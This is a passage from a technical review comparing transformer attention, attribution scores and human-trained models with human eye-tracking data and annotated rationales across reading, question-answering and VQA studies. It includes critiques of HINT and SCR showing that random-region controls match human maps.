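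Fine-tuning BERT on the task left the agreement between its attention flow and human gaze almost unchanged. This may be due more to how attention flow works than to fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning mostly alters the later layers, which hardly affects the flow if it depends mainly on bottlenecks elsewhere. In *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, Mouratidi and Poesio (2025) cite later work in which fine-tuning did raise agreement when researchers used gradient scores.

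### The same 48 sentences, read twice

Some of the differences between conditions could arise because participants read different sentences in each. ZuCo contains 48 Wikipedia sentences that all participants read both normally and in the relation search, which removes this problem.

| Compared with total reading time on the 48 sentences | Normal reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
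| BERT fine-tuned on relations, flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BERT, last-layer average | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer average | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| T5, last-layer average | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| BERT fine-tuned on relations, last-layer average | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Gaze during normal reading correlated with gaze during the search at 0.72, so it predicted search gaze better than any model did, though BERT's attention flow was close. Attention flow, word rarity and E-Z Reader all matched gaze during normal reading better than gaze during the search. Brandl and colleagues infer that attention flow does not reflect how people adapt their gaze to a task.

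The published figures allow a rough check. If $M$ is the model's score, $N$ normal reading and $T$ the relation search, all on the same scale, the model's correlation with the change in gaze is

$$\frac{\rho_{MT}-\rho_{MN}}{\sqrt{2-2\rho_{TN}}}=\frac{0.62-0.69}{\sqrt{2-2\times0.72}}\approx-0.09$$

BERT's flow thus contains almost no information about which words gain or lose attention when people start searching. This is unsurprising for untrained BERT, which had no instruction to search for anything. The fine-tuned version had learned to classify relations, but its flow gives -0.08. Its last-layer average gives about 0.11, so the task may have a slight effect in the later layers, but 48 sentences are too few to be sure.

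Noise probably explains part of the lower agreement in the search condition. Hollenstein and colleagues report counts that work out to about 0.64 first-pass fixations per word for each reader in normal reading and 0.50 in the search. The search averages are therefore noisier, and the comparison includes no human ceiling for either condition.

The order of the sessions is another weakness. Everyone read the sentences normally in the first session and searched them in the second, so some of the change could come from familiarity with them. Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues (2023), in *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification*, advise against comparing the two conditions in this release, mainly because brain recordings vary from day to day. The second release alternates blocks of normal reading and searching within one session and has 63 repeated sentences, so it would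 be better for repeating the test.

### Rare words and nouns

Brandl and colleagues also grouped the words by how predictable they were from the preceding text. The transformers' attention flow agreed better with gaze on predictable words, while E-Z Reader reached 0.3 to 0.4 even on the least predictable ones. On film reviews, the transformers agreed with gaze better than E-Z Reader did only on the most predictable words, with a probability above 0.03.

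A similar weakness appeared within parts of speech. On film reviews, attention flow correlated with reading time at 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns, whereas E-Z Reader's agreement was much the same for every class. Correlations usually fall when the items are more alike, but a drop from about 0.6 to 0.16 is large. Much of the overall agreement must come from differences between classes, such as higher scores for nouns than for "the" and "of". Explaining why a model judged a review as positive requires knowing which content words mattered, and flow and gaze hardly agreed on those.

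### Feeding BERT the most important words first

These correlations don't show which words a model needs. To find out, Brandl and colleagues gave BERT models fine-tuned on each task only the highest-ranked word of a sentence, then the two highest-ranked, and so on. They measured the probability of the correct answer after each addition. With a good ranking, this probability rises early. In the ZuCo sentence "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", "mesmerizing" should help more than "film".

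The relevance scores of the two small networks gave the best rankings on both tasks, better than the attention flow of any transformer. Human gaze came next in the relation search, so it was a better guide to the words BERT needed than BERT's own attention flow. Human maps similarly beat attribution methods in Shen's study. On film reviews, gaze was only as useful as E-Z Reader, which simulates reading without any task.

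The difference fits what the participants were doing. In the relation search they had to find particular evidence in every sentence, and their gaze was more useful than simulated ordinary reading. On most film reviews they had nothing to decide. The kind of evidence may matter too, since relations depend heavily on names, which tend to be rare and which readers look at longer anyway, while sentiment often depends on a common adjective. Adjectives came first more often in the CNN's rankings than in the other rankings, which mostly began with nouns.

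The rankings that helped BERT most came from the CNN's relevance scores, which correlated with reading time at only 0.26 and 0.18, even though Brandl and colleagues had chosen their settings to agree with gaze as well as possible. BERT's flow agreed with gaze at about 0.6 but was less useful to BERT. A researcher who judged the explanations by their agreement with gaze would therefore have chosen the more plausible one over the more faithful one.

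Brandl and colleagues relate this to sparsity, which is how much a score concentrates on a few words. They measured sparsity with entropy, given here as the equivalent number of equally weighted words.

| Score | Film reviews | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every word | 17 | 17 |
| BERT, flow | 12 | 12 |
| Human gaze | 11 | 10 |
| Small CNN, relevance scores | 8 | 8 |
| Small attention network, relevance scores | 4 | 4 |

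The sparser scores did better, but sparsity cannot be the cause, because the test uses only the words' ranking by score. Squaring every score would make the scores sparser without changing the ranking, so the result would be the same. A more likely reason is that the small networks learned only the task, so their scores pick out the words that decide the answer. Human gaze also includes the time it takes to read a word, whether or not the task depends on that word.

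The test has limits. A sentence reduced to two or three words is unlike anything in BERT's fine-tuning data, so the model may respond to it oddly. The test also measures which words are enough for an answer on their own, so it can miss a word such as "not", which has an effect only in combination with others.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, which processes a whole sentence at once, whereas most of today's large language models are decoders, which use only the preceding words. Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with the decoder Llama 3.1-8B on ZuCo's normal reading and relation search. Before each sentence, they added instructions similar to those the participants received. The table shows correlations averaged over several gaze measures, which were so closely related that a single combined measure captured 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the main ones.

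| Model and score | Normal reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first-layer attention | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT, flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| BERT, gradient scores | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama, second-layer attention | 0.40 | About the same |
| Llama, flow | -0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama, gradient scores | 0.27 | 0.18 |

These are the best single layers for attention. Llama agreed less with readers on every score. The instructions did not make either model match the search better than it matched normal reading.

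Mouratidi and Poesio also ran a control that the earlier study lacked. They added each model's score to a regression on word length, frequency, surprisal and whether a word was a content word, and tested it on unseen data. Every BERT score improved the prediction, and with flow the regression explained about half of the variation. Llama's attention and gradient scores also improved the prediction, and with attention the regression explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation, but Llama's flow scores helped in only one of four comparisons. Word length and frequency therefore do not fully explain BERT's agreement with gaze, at least as far as a linear regression can control for them.

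The poor result for flow in Llama may come from the method. In a decoder, words can pass information only to later positions, so early words reach more positions and get higher flows regardless of the sentence's content. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias. Metzger and colleagues correct it by rescaling the flows so that all words would score the same if every attention weight were equal. Real attention weights are far from equal, since decoders often put a large weight on the first token, and Mouratidi and Poesio suspect that the correction weakens the signal. Position may also lower the agreement of Llama's plain attention, because each word's score was the average attention it received from all the other words, and late words receive attention from fewer of them.

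The comparison cannot show that decoders in general are less like human readers, because Llama also has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT and a different training objective. Mouratidi and Poesio acknowledge that they cannot separate size from architecture. A fairer test would compare an encoder and a decoder of equal size, trained on the same text. Size may matter less than the choice of layer. *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of research on gaze and language models by Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026), reports that the time people spend on words has matched attention in earlier layers best, and that the match does not simply follow the number of parameters.

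### Where the eyes jump back to

Reading time may be the wrong measure for a decoder, whose attention weights link each word to earlier ones. Readers also return to earlier words, so one can compare these returns with the attention weights for each pair of words. If people often jump back from the seventh word to the third, one can check whether the model gives the third word a large weight when it processes the seventh.

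*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) reports that the attention of larger models resembled human eye movements more closely, while instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the resemblance. Gao, Ma and colleagues extended this work to brain recordings in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*. In *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) summarises their finding that larger models matched both behaviour and brain activity better, while instruction tuning brought no similar benefit. Studies of surprisal, which measures how unexpected the current word is, usually find the opposite, but the two findings are compatible because attention weights measure which earlier words the model uses.

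Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, used the same approach to test whether training on images makes a model process text more like a human. In their data, 52 people read 148 sentences from science articles in a brain scanner. They used the attention weights for 7,421 pairs of words to predict how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to the other, and tested each prediction on an article they had left out.

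Two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, predicted these jumps slightly better than the text-only models they were built from, although neither received any images in the test. A third pair showed no significant difference. Wu and colleagues used a regression to combine the attention heads, so the result shows that the weights contain information about rereading, not that any single attention map resembles a record of gaze. If readers and models both favour nearby words, that could also explain some of the agreement.

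These studies all used ordinary reading. *Do Cantonese-Adapted Language Models Better Predict Cantonese Reading?* (2026) compared ordinary reading with searching a text for information, using surprisal and related measures from four language models instead of attention. For the first fixation on a word, all four models improved predictions more during the search. For later fixations and total reading time, CantoneseLLM-7B still helped more during the search, but the other models often helped more during ordinary reading.

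## Answering questions about a text: gaze compared with marked evidence

To answer a question about a whole passage, people have to find the relevant part and often combine it with other parts. Datasets of such questions usually include the words that annotators marked as the answer or as the evidence for it. Researchers can therefore compare a model's attention or attribution scores with both gaze and the marked words for the same text.

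### Film plots with five possible answers

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, tracked the eyes of 23 native English speakers as they read 32 film plots of about 200 to 250 words. The plots came from MovieQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about films. They compared models only with trials in which people could see the plot, the question and five possible answers. People answered at least 93 per cent of these questions correctly.

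The models were an LSTM, a CNN and XLNet, a transformer. Sood and colleagues used nine trained versions of each and averaged their attention weights. They took XLNet's weights from its last layer. They then measured how far a model's attention was from human gaze with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(H\parallel M)=\sum_w H(w)\log\frac{H(w)}{M(w)}$$

Here $H(w)$ is the share of gaze on word $w$ and $M(w)$ is the share of attention on it. A lower divergence means closer agreement. The last column shows the rank correlation, across plots, between the divergence and how many of the nine versions answered correctly.

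| Model | Accuracy on the validation set | Correct versions and divergence from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | -0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | -0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | -0.16 (not significant) |

The LSTM and the CNN answered correctly more often on plots where their attention was closer to human gaze. XLNet was the most accurate model, but its accuracy showed no such relation, and its attention was significantly further from gaze than the LSTM's. Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention does not guarantee the best performance.

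The XLNet result is weak evidence that agreement with gaze doesn't matter for that model. Nearly all its versions answered the questions on these plots correctly, so their accuracy hardly varied and agreement had little to predict. The last layer may also have been a poor choice, as it was for BERT.

The strong correlations for the other two models could come entirely from differences between the easy and difficult plots, or between the people who read them. Sood and colleagues chose 16 difficult plots, on which most LSTM and CNN versions failed, and 16 easy ones, on which most succeeded. Eighteen people read the difficult plots, and five other people read the easy ones. If every easy plot had a lower divergence than every difficult one, the rank correlation would be about -0.75 even with no relation within either set. Separate correlations for the easy and difficult plots would show whether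 there is a relation within each set.

### Recording gaze with a webcam

Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023), in *WebQAmGaze*, tried ordinary webcams as a cheaper alternative to laboratory eye tracking and paid annotation. They used them to record 600 people reading English, German, Spanish or Turkish. Of these, 350 were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 240 were volunteers at their own computers, and 10 were in a laboratory.

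Each person read five texts normally and then five with the question shown in advance. In the second part, they pressed a key as soon as they found the answer. The questions came from XQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs in which annotators marked the answer to each question.

The free program WebGazer estimated gaze position from webcam images after participants had looked at a series of points on the screen. Ribeiro and colleagues excluded 247 people, mostly because they answered fewer than half the questions correctly or their recordings had fewer than ten measurements per second. The remaining recordings averaged 25 measurements per second, compared with 1,000 for a good laboratory tracker.

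WebGazer's developers reported an average error of about 4.2 degrees, roughly twice the width of the fovea. In WebQAmGaze, the average error was between 77 and 138 pixels, depending on the screen resolution. The word "in" was 48 pixels wide, "competitive" was 150, and the lines of the XQuAD texts were about 72 pixels apart. A typical error could therefore place a fixation on a neighbouring word or the wrong line.

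Averaging over many people removes part of this error. Participants also read a few texts from MECO, for which laboratory recordings exist. Relative reading times from the webcam and the laboratory correlated at 0.58 to 0.64 for the English texts. The highest correlation, 0.76, was for a Turkish text with 117 webcam readers, and the lowest, 0.35, was for a Turkish text with four.

Word length may account for some of this agreement. Long words take longer to read, and they also cover more of the screen, so more misplaced fixations land on them. Ribeiro and colleagues did not control for length in this comparison.

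### Can gaze locate the answer?

In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used the part of WebQAmGaze in which people knew the question. Their data came from 126 readers of English, 51 of Spanish and 19 of German. The texts averaged 80 to 97 words and punctuation marks, and the answers two or three.

They averaged relative reading times over people and computed the AUC, which here is the probability that a word in the marked answer has a longer reading time than a word outside it. The mean AUC was about 0.60 for English and Spanish and 0.70 for German, where chance is 0.50. Excluding people with poor webcam accuracy and those who answered wrongly made little difference.

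Even these modest values may not show that people lingered on the answer. Participants stopped reading when they found it, so the words after it often had no reading time at all. Suppose someone spends the same time on every word up to and including the answer, then stops. If a share $p$ of the other words comes before the answer, the answer ties with those and beats the rest:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac p2+(1-p)=1-\frac p2$$

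An answer a quarter of the way through the text would get an AUC of about 0.88. If answers were equally likely anywhere in the text, the average would be 0.75. In the English data, the AUC did fall when the answer came later, and Brandl and colleagues suggest the same cause. Comparing the answer only with the words before it would remove this advantage.

Better recordings improved the result. For two sets of English texts, Brandl and colleagues recruited 19 unpaid volunteers, whose webcam accuracy was higher than that of the paid workers. The volunteers' median AUC was 0.77 to 0.81. Everyone in the laboratory group used the same laptop in the same lighting, but accuracy varied widely. For people without glasses, an average of 54 per cent of gaze measurements fell within 100 pixels of the target, compared with only 20 per cent for the four who wore them.

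### Ranking attribution methods by gaze and by rationale

Brandl and colleagues then asked whether gaze could replace rationales in choosing an attribution method. They trained four multilingual transformers to mark the answer in a text and applied five methods to each: first-layer attention, last-layer attention, attention multiplied through all layers, gradients multiplied by the input, and relevance scores passed backwards through the network. They ranked the methods by how much of the human evidence fell on the words each method scored highest, using the marked answers as evidence in one ranking and gaze in the other.

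The two rankings correlated significantly for 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. Brandl and colleagues see this as support for gaze as a cheap alternative when rationales are unavailable, but they do not think webcam data can fully replace good rationales yet.

Agreement on the ranking is a weak test with only five methods, because two rankings that swap the best two still have a correlation of 0.90. A correlation of 0.52 over five items would not be significant, so the calculation presumably pooled the three training runs of each model, which are not independent tests of the methods.

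Where the rankings differed, first-layer attention tended to rank higher against gaze, while the two gradient-based methods usually ranked higher against rationales. Morger and colleagues found that first-layer attention also matches ordinary reading, so a method may score well against gaze because it reflects general reading habits that have little to do with the question.

The rationales are biased too. The models' task was to mark the same words as the annotators, so a method could score well by pointing at the model's output. Relevance scores located the marked answer with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.96, well above gaze in most cases. But a model also has to use other words to recognise the answer, and the rationales omit them.

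### Marked evidence and reading effort

Annotators mark a rationale after reading the text, by judging which words support the answer. A gaze recording captures the reading process itself, including the search for the relevant sentence, trouble with unfamiliar words and returns to check something. A long reading time can result from any of these, and researchers cannot tell which from the recording alone.

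Suppose people read "The bridge by Krzysztof Wolny opened in May" to find out when the bridge opened. The table shows invented average reading times, the marked answer, and the words' ranks under two attribution methods.

| Word | Reading time | Marked | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 50 ms | No | 7 | 6 |
| bridge | 260 ms | No | 4 | 3 |
| by | 80 ms | No | 8 | 7 |
| Krzysztof | 540 ms | No | 5 | 1 |
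| Wolny | 330 ms | No | 6 | 2 |
| opened | 290 ms | No | 2 | 4 |
| in | 70 ms | No | 3 | 8 |
| May | 210 ms | Yes | 1 | 5 |

Readers recognise "May" quickly because it is short and familiar, and they spend more than twice as long on "Krzysztof", which is irrelevant to the question. Only three of the seven other words have shorter reading times than the answer, which gives an AUC of 0.43.

Method A ranks the answer first and has an AUC of 1 against the rationale, but its rank correlation with reading time is only 0.17. Method B ranks the architect's name first and has an AUC of 0.43, but its correlation with reading time is 0.90. A researcher would prefer method A when judging by the rationale and method B when judging by reading time.

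People look for fairly long at "opened", which the rationale leaves out. The word is useful because without it "May" could be the month of some other event. A broader rationale would include "opened in May". Rationales therefore depend on the instructions to annotators, and some disagreement between gaze and a rationale occurs because annotators marked too little.

Longer reading can also be a sign of a wrong answer. In WebQAmGaze, people who knew the question spent an average of 23.2 seconds on a text when they answered correctly and 28.9 seconds when they answered wrongly. The share of reading time they spent on the answer did not differ significantly between the two cases.

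### Reading with and without the question

Recording gaze on the same text under two conditions can help separate the effect of evidence from the effect of difficulty. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) did this in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, with 269 people who read paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. One group saw the question before the paragraph and the other only afterwards. For every question, annotators had marked a critical span, the part of the paragraph with the information needed to answer it. The correct answer usually does not appear there word for word.

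Malmaud and colleagues divided each person's time on a word by that person's total time on the paragraph. People who knew the question spent significantly longer on words inside the critical span than on words outside it. People who did not know the question spent slightly less time on words inside the span than on words outside it. Both groups read the same words, so word length and frequency cannot explain the difference between them.

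In the bridge example, suppose people reading without the question spend 160 of 2,000 milliseconds on "May" and 640 on "Krzysztof". With the question, they spend 210 and 540 of 1,830 milliseconds. The share for "May" rises from 8.0 to 11.5 per cent, while that for "Krzysztof" falls from 32.0 to 29.5 per cent. People still spend longer on the name, but the share rises for the answer, "May". Comparing a model's scores with this change would be a better test of whether the model picks out the evidence, although the difference between two recordings is noisier than either one.

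The extended OneStop corpus is large enough for such comparisons. *OneStop*, published in December 2025, contains recordings of 360 native speakers, half of whom knew the question in advance. Those who did spent an average of 23.1 minutes reading the articles, compared with 28.9 minutes for the others, and answered 86.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 81.2 per cent. The average calibration error was 0.24 degrees, or about 0.7 letters. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) describes a later extension that adds 278 people reading English as a second language, 124 of whom knew the question in advance.

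Each OneStop paragraph has three questions, two with largely the same critical span and one with a different span. For each question, 20 people read the paragraph with that question in mind. Researchers can therefore score a model's map for one question against gaze for another question about the same text, a control the VQA studies lacked. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) uses the same design to infer from people's eye movements what they wanted to find out.

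The critical spans are less precise than the answers in XQuAD. They average about 32 words in paragraphs of roughly 100 to 120, so more than a quarter of the text counts as evidence. Gaze might show which words within a span people relied on, but word length and difficulty affect reading times there too.

Readers can also find the evidence and misunderstand it. One wrong answer to each OneStop question is a plausible misreading of the critical span. According to *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024), people chose this answer in 10.3 per cent of trials in one reading condition and 7.7 per cent in the other. A gaze map from such a trial might mark the right words even though the reader misunderstood them.

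### First reading and rereading

*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people who read the question first. Chinese university students read English passages from school examinations and answered 800 multiple-choice questions, some about details and others about the passage as a whole. Twenty-five students answered each question.

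The transformers were BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Each had 144 attention heads, and Zou and colleagues used regression to predict each word's reading time from the heads' attention weights. The table gives the approximate correlation between predicted and actual reading times.

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of a word to the words in the question | 0.2 |
| Attention in a recurrent network trained on the task | 0.1 |
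| Transformers with random parameters | 0.3 |
| Pretrained transformers | 0.5 |
| Transformers trained on the task | Above 0.5 for details, no gain for general questions |

Zou and colleagues conclude that human attention in this task resembles attention in networks optimised for the same task, but their results support a weaker claim. Most of the agreement was already there after general pretraining, and training on the task improved it only for questions about details. Much of the agreement also depended on the regression, since a plain average of the 144 heads in the trained models reached only 0.3.

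The trained models' attention still had a correlation of about 0.3 with reading time after Zou and colleagues removed the effects of a word's position on the screen, length, frequency and surprisal. Another group of people had marked the words that contributed most to answering each question. Removing the effect of these marks as well lowered the correlation to about 0.2. Attention and reading time therefore shared some information about relevance, and something else that neither the marks nor the text features captured.

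Relevance to the question affected rereading of a word more than the first reading, while word features such as length affected both about equally. Total reading time combines first reading and rereading, so researchers who want to use gaze to identify evidence might do better to count returns to a word.

The models showed a similar split. Attention in shallow layers depended more on text features, and attention in the deep layers of the trained models depended on relevance to the question. This may explain why first-layer attention matches ordinary reading so well but matches rationales less well.

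### Giving the question to a language model

In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) used OneStop to test whether a language model predicts reading times better when it also receives the question. They measured how much adding surprisal improved predictions based on word length and frequency. Of 30 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the smallest, Pythia-70m, predicted reading times best, so they used it for the main analysis.

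Surprisal was less useful for people who knew the question than for people who did not. Putting the question before the paragraph in the model's input did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.25), and adding instructions like those the participants received did not help either. The larger models gave similar results.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues consider two explanations. Language models may represent the task differently from people, or surprisal may be the wrong quantity, because people can skim an irrelevant sentence even if it is hard to predict. The second explanation fits the bridge example. The question makes "opened" more predictable but leaves the architect's name just as surprising, even though a reader now has a reason to skip it.

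Their analysis may also have missed part of the effect. It left out words that people skipped, and it mainly measured the first reading of a word. Zou and colleagues found that the question influenced first reading less than rereading.

Models and people differed more clearly on a second reading of the same paragraph. With the earlier copy in its input, a model could predict almost every word, so surprisal fell close to zero and in most cases no longer predicted reading times. People read faster the second time but still spent longer on some words than others.

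## Training models to look where people look

Researchers can test whether more human-like attention makes a model more accurate by training a model to have it. Sood and colleagues built human-like weights into the network in MULAN. Other researchers add a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This term grows as the model's attention map departs from a human one.

An added term can also affect training in ways unrelated to the human maps, such as by reducing overfitting. A gain over a model trained without the term therefore isn't enough to show that the maps helped. Showing that also requires comparing the model with one trained with the same term on maps that contain no useful human information, such as random maps.

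### Pulling attention towards a human map

Qiao and colleagues needed a map for every question in the second version of the VQA dataset, but the mouse maps of Das and colleagues cover only part of the first. They therefore used their Human Attention Network (HAN), which had learned to predict the mouse maps, to generate a new map for every question. They then trained an existing VQA model with the loss

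$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{196}(a_i-h_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the model's attention to cell $i$ of a 14 by 14 grid, $h_i$ is the value in HAN's map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term.

Accuracy rose from 61.55 to 61.66 per cent for a model with one attention map, and from 61.84 to 61.99 per cent for a model with two. Qiao and colleagues conclude that human-like attention improves performance, but the larger gain is 15 more correct answers in 10,000. They don't report repeated training runs or a comparison with random maps, so the gain could come from chance or from the added term itself. In their published equations, the term also applies to the output of an extra layer that combines the attention maps, while the answer depends on the original maps.

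### HINT: a ranking loss on gradients

A VQA model can attend to the right part of an image and still not use what is there to answer the question. When asked the colour of green bananas, it may answer "yellow" because that was the usual answer in training. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore developed Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which trains a model's gradient attributions to align with human attention maps.

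HINT first gives each region proposed by an object detector a human score. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average value of the human map inside the region and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it, the score is

$$s=\frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}}$$

The model's score $g_r$ for region $r$ is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while gradients have no fixed range, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. Its loss is

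$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}|g_{r'}-g_r|+\lambda L_{\text{answer}}$$

where $S$ contains every pair of regions that the model ranks differently from the human map.

Suppose the human scores are 0.8 for the bananas, 0.5 for the fruit stand and 0.3 for the wall, and the model's scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The model wrongly ranks the bananas below the stand and the wall. Its scores in these two pairs differ by 0.3 and 0.1, so the ranking term is 0.4. The term is zero when the model ranks all three regions in the human order. Training to reduce it can change every layer between the image features and the answer, whereas a loss on attention weights has no direct effect on the layers after them.

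Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, which rearranges the VQA data so that answer frequencies differ between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" in training, and "volleyball" in the test. A model that relies on common answers from training does badly on the test. The researchers had human maps for only about 6 per cent of the VQA data.

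| Training of the UpDown model | VQA-CP, all questions | Yes/no | Number | Other | Ordinary VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 39.49% | 45.21% | 11.96% | 42.98% | 62.85% |
| Ranking loss on attention weights | 39.37% | 43.02% | 11.89% | 45.00% | 63.24% |
| Ranking loss on gradients (HINT) | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% | 63.38% |

HINT, which applies its loss to gradients, gained 7.24 points on VQA-CP, while applying the same loss to attention weights gained nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues' explanation is that gradients more faithfully reflect which regions affect the model's answer. When they masked regions one at a time, the effect on the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

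The results by question type give reason for doubt. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes/no questions but fell slightly on number questions, even though counting objects depends heavily on looking in the right places.

### Random regions work as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the missing control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They tested HINT and a related method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), which penalises a model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. For SCR, they derived the important regions from people's written explanations.

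They then replaced the human scores in three ways. In the first, they subtracted every score from 1, so the least relevant regions became the most important. In the second, they gave each region a random score and kept it throughout training. In the third, they drew new random scores for every pass through the training data, so the model never had a consistent target. The table shows average accuracies over five runs.

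| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP training | HINT, VQA-CP test | HINT, ordinary VQA | SCR, VQA-CP training | SCR, VQA-CP test | SCR, ordinary VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| Fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
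| Changing random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

On the VQA-CP test, training with human regions was never more than 0.2 points better than training with the wrong regions, while the methods gained about eight points over UpDown. No difference between versions of the same method was significant. The human content of the maps therefore did not cause the gain.

Training HINT on human maps brought its gradients slightly closer to those maps. The rank correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 after training on random regions and 0.01 for UpDown. On ordinary VQA, HINT lost one to two points less when trained on human maps than on the wrong regions, though SCR did no better with human regions than with random ones. Even with human maps, the region that most influenced a correct HINT answer was outside the three most relevant regions in 70 per cent of cases.

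HINT lowered accuracy on ordinary VQA in Shrestha and colleagues' study but raised it slightly in the original one. They attribute the difference to the training data. They fine-tuned only on questions with human maps, while the original study also used questions without maps.

### Forgetting the common answers

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, which means any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training, and the reverse is true in the test. Suppose "no" is correct for 70 per cent of the yes/no questions in training and 30 per cent in the test. A model that always answers "no" would score 70 per cent in training and 30 per cent in the test, while one that guesses at random would score about 50 per cent in both. The random model would score about 20 points higher in the test,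 though neither model uses the image.

Every version of HINT and SCR lost between 8 and 14 points on the VQA-CP training questions. With human maps, HINT's test accuracy rose from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent on yes/no questions but only from 47.2 to 47.5 per cent on "other" questions. With fixed random regions, it reached 66.9 per cent on yes/no questions and 46.9 per cent on "other" questions.

To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human maps with a term that rewards the model for giving every answer a probability of zero:

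$$L=\text{BCE}(P,\text{correct answers})+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(P,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that compares each predicted probability with a target. If the model gives a correct answer the probability $p$, that answer contributes $-\log p-\lambda\log(1-p)$ to the loss. This is lowest at

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

so with $\lambda=1$, training pulls the probability of a correct answer towards one half instead of 1. The term contains no information about image regions. Applied to a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions, it still raised VQA-CP accuracy from 40.1 to 48.9 per cent, slightly above HINT and almost level with SCR. It also did less damage on ordinary VQA, where accuracy was 62.6 per cent.

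The simpler method shows that regularization alone can produce a gain of this size. Together with the result with random regions, this is strong evidence that HINT's improvement on VQA-CP also came from regularization.

The design of the test makes such gains easy to achieve. Teney, Kafle, Shrestha, Kanan and colleagues point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. The dataset also has no official validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test questions. Under these conditions, any method with an adjustable setting that weakens common answers can score well. Even a program that answered at random beat the best published results on some types of question.

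### Replies and later tests

A better method might still be able to use the maps, despite the random-region result. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four additional loss terms. For the banana question, a model has to answer correctly when it receives only the bananas, become uncertain when they are missing, give little importance to the stand and the wall, and have gradients that match the annotation. HINT used only the last of these.

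On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, VisFIS improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on questions with shifted answer frequencies. Random annotations did not produce the improvement, which suggests that it came from the content of the annotations rather than a general effect of the added loss terms. The relevant objects in CLEVR-XAI are known from the way each scene was built, so the result shows that a model can learn from correct regions, but not whether records of where people look are a good source of them.

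Ying and colleagues also found that plausible explanations went with more accurate answers only when they were also faithful. This may help explain why the loss on attention weights failed on VQA-CP, since that loss can make an attention map look more human without changing what the answer depends on.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, examined whether tests like VQA-CP require a model to use the relevant part of the image. They argue that a model should need both the right regions and correct reasoning about them to answer correctly. Better use of the image therefore may not raise accuracy if the model reasons poorly. Higher accuracy on a test that allows shortcuts also isn't evidence that the model uses the image better.

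Models can answer questions correctly on existing tests without properly relying on the relevant image regions. On GQA-CP-large, which changes answer frequencies in the GQA dataset, UpDown answered 44.6 per cent of questions correctly, but it had not properly relied on the relevant regions in two thirds of those cases. The proportion was similar on another GQA test, and most correct answers on VQA-CP also had this problem.

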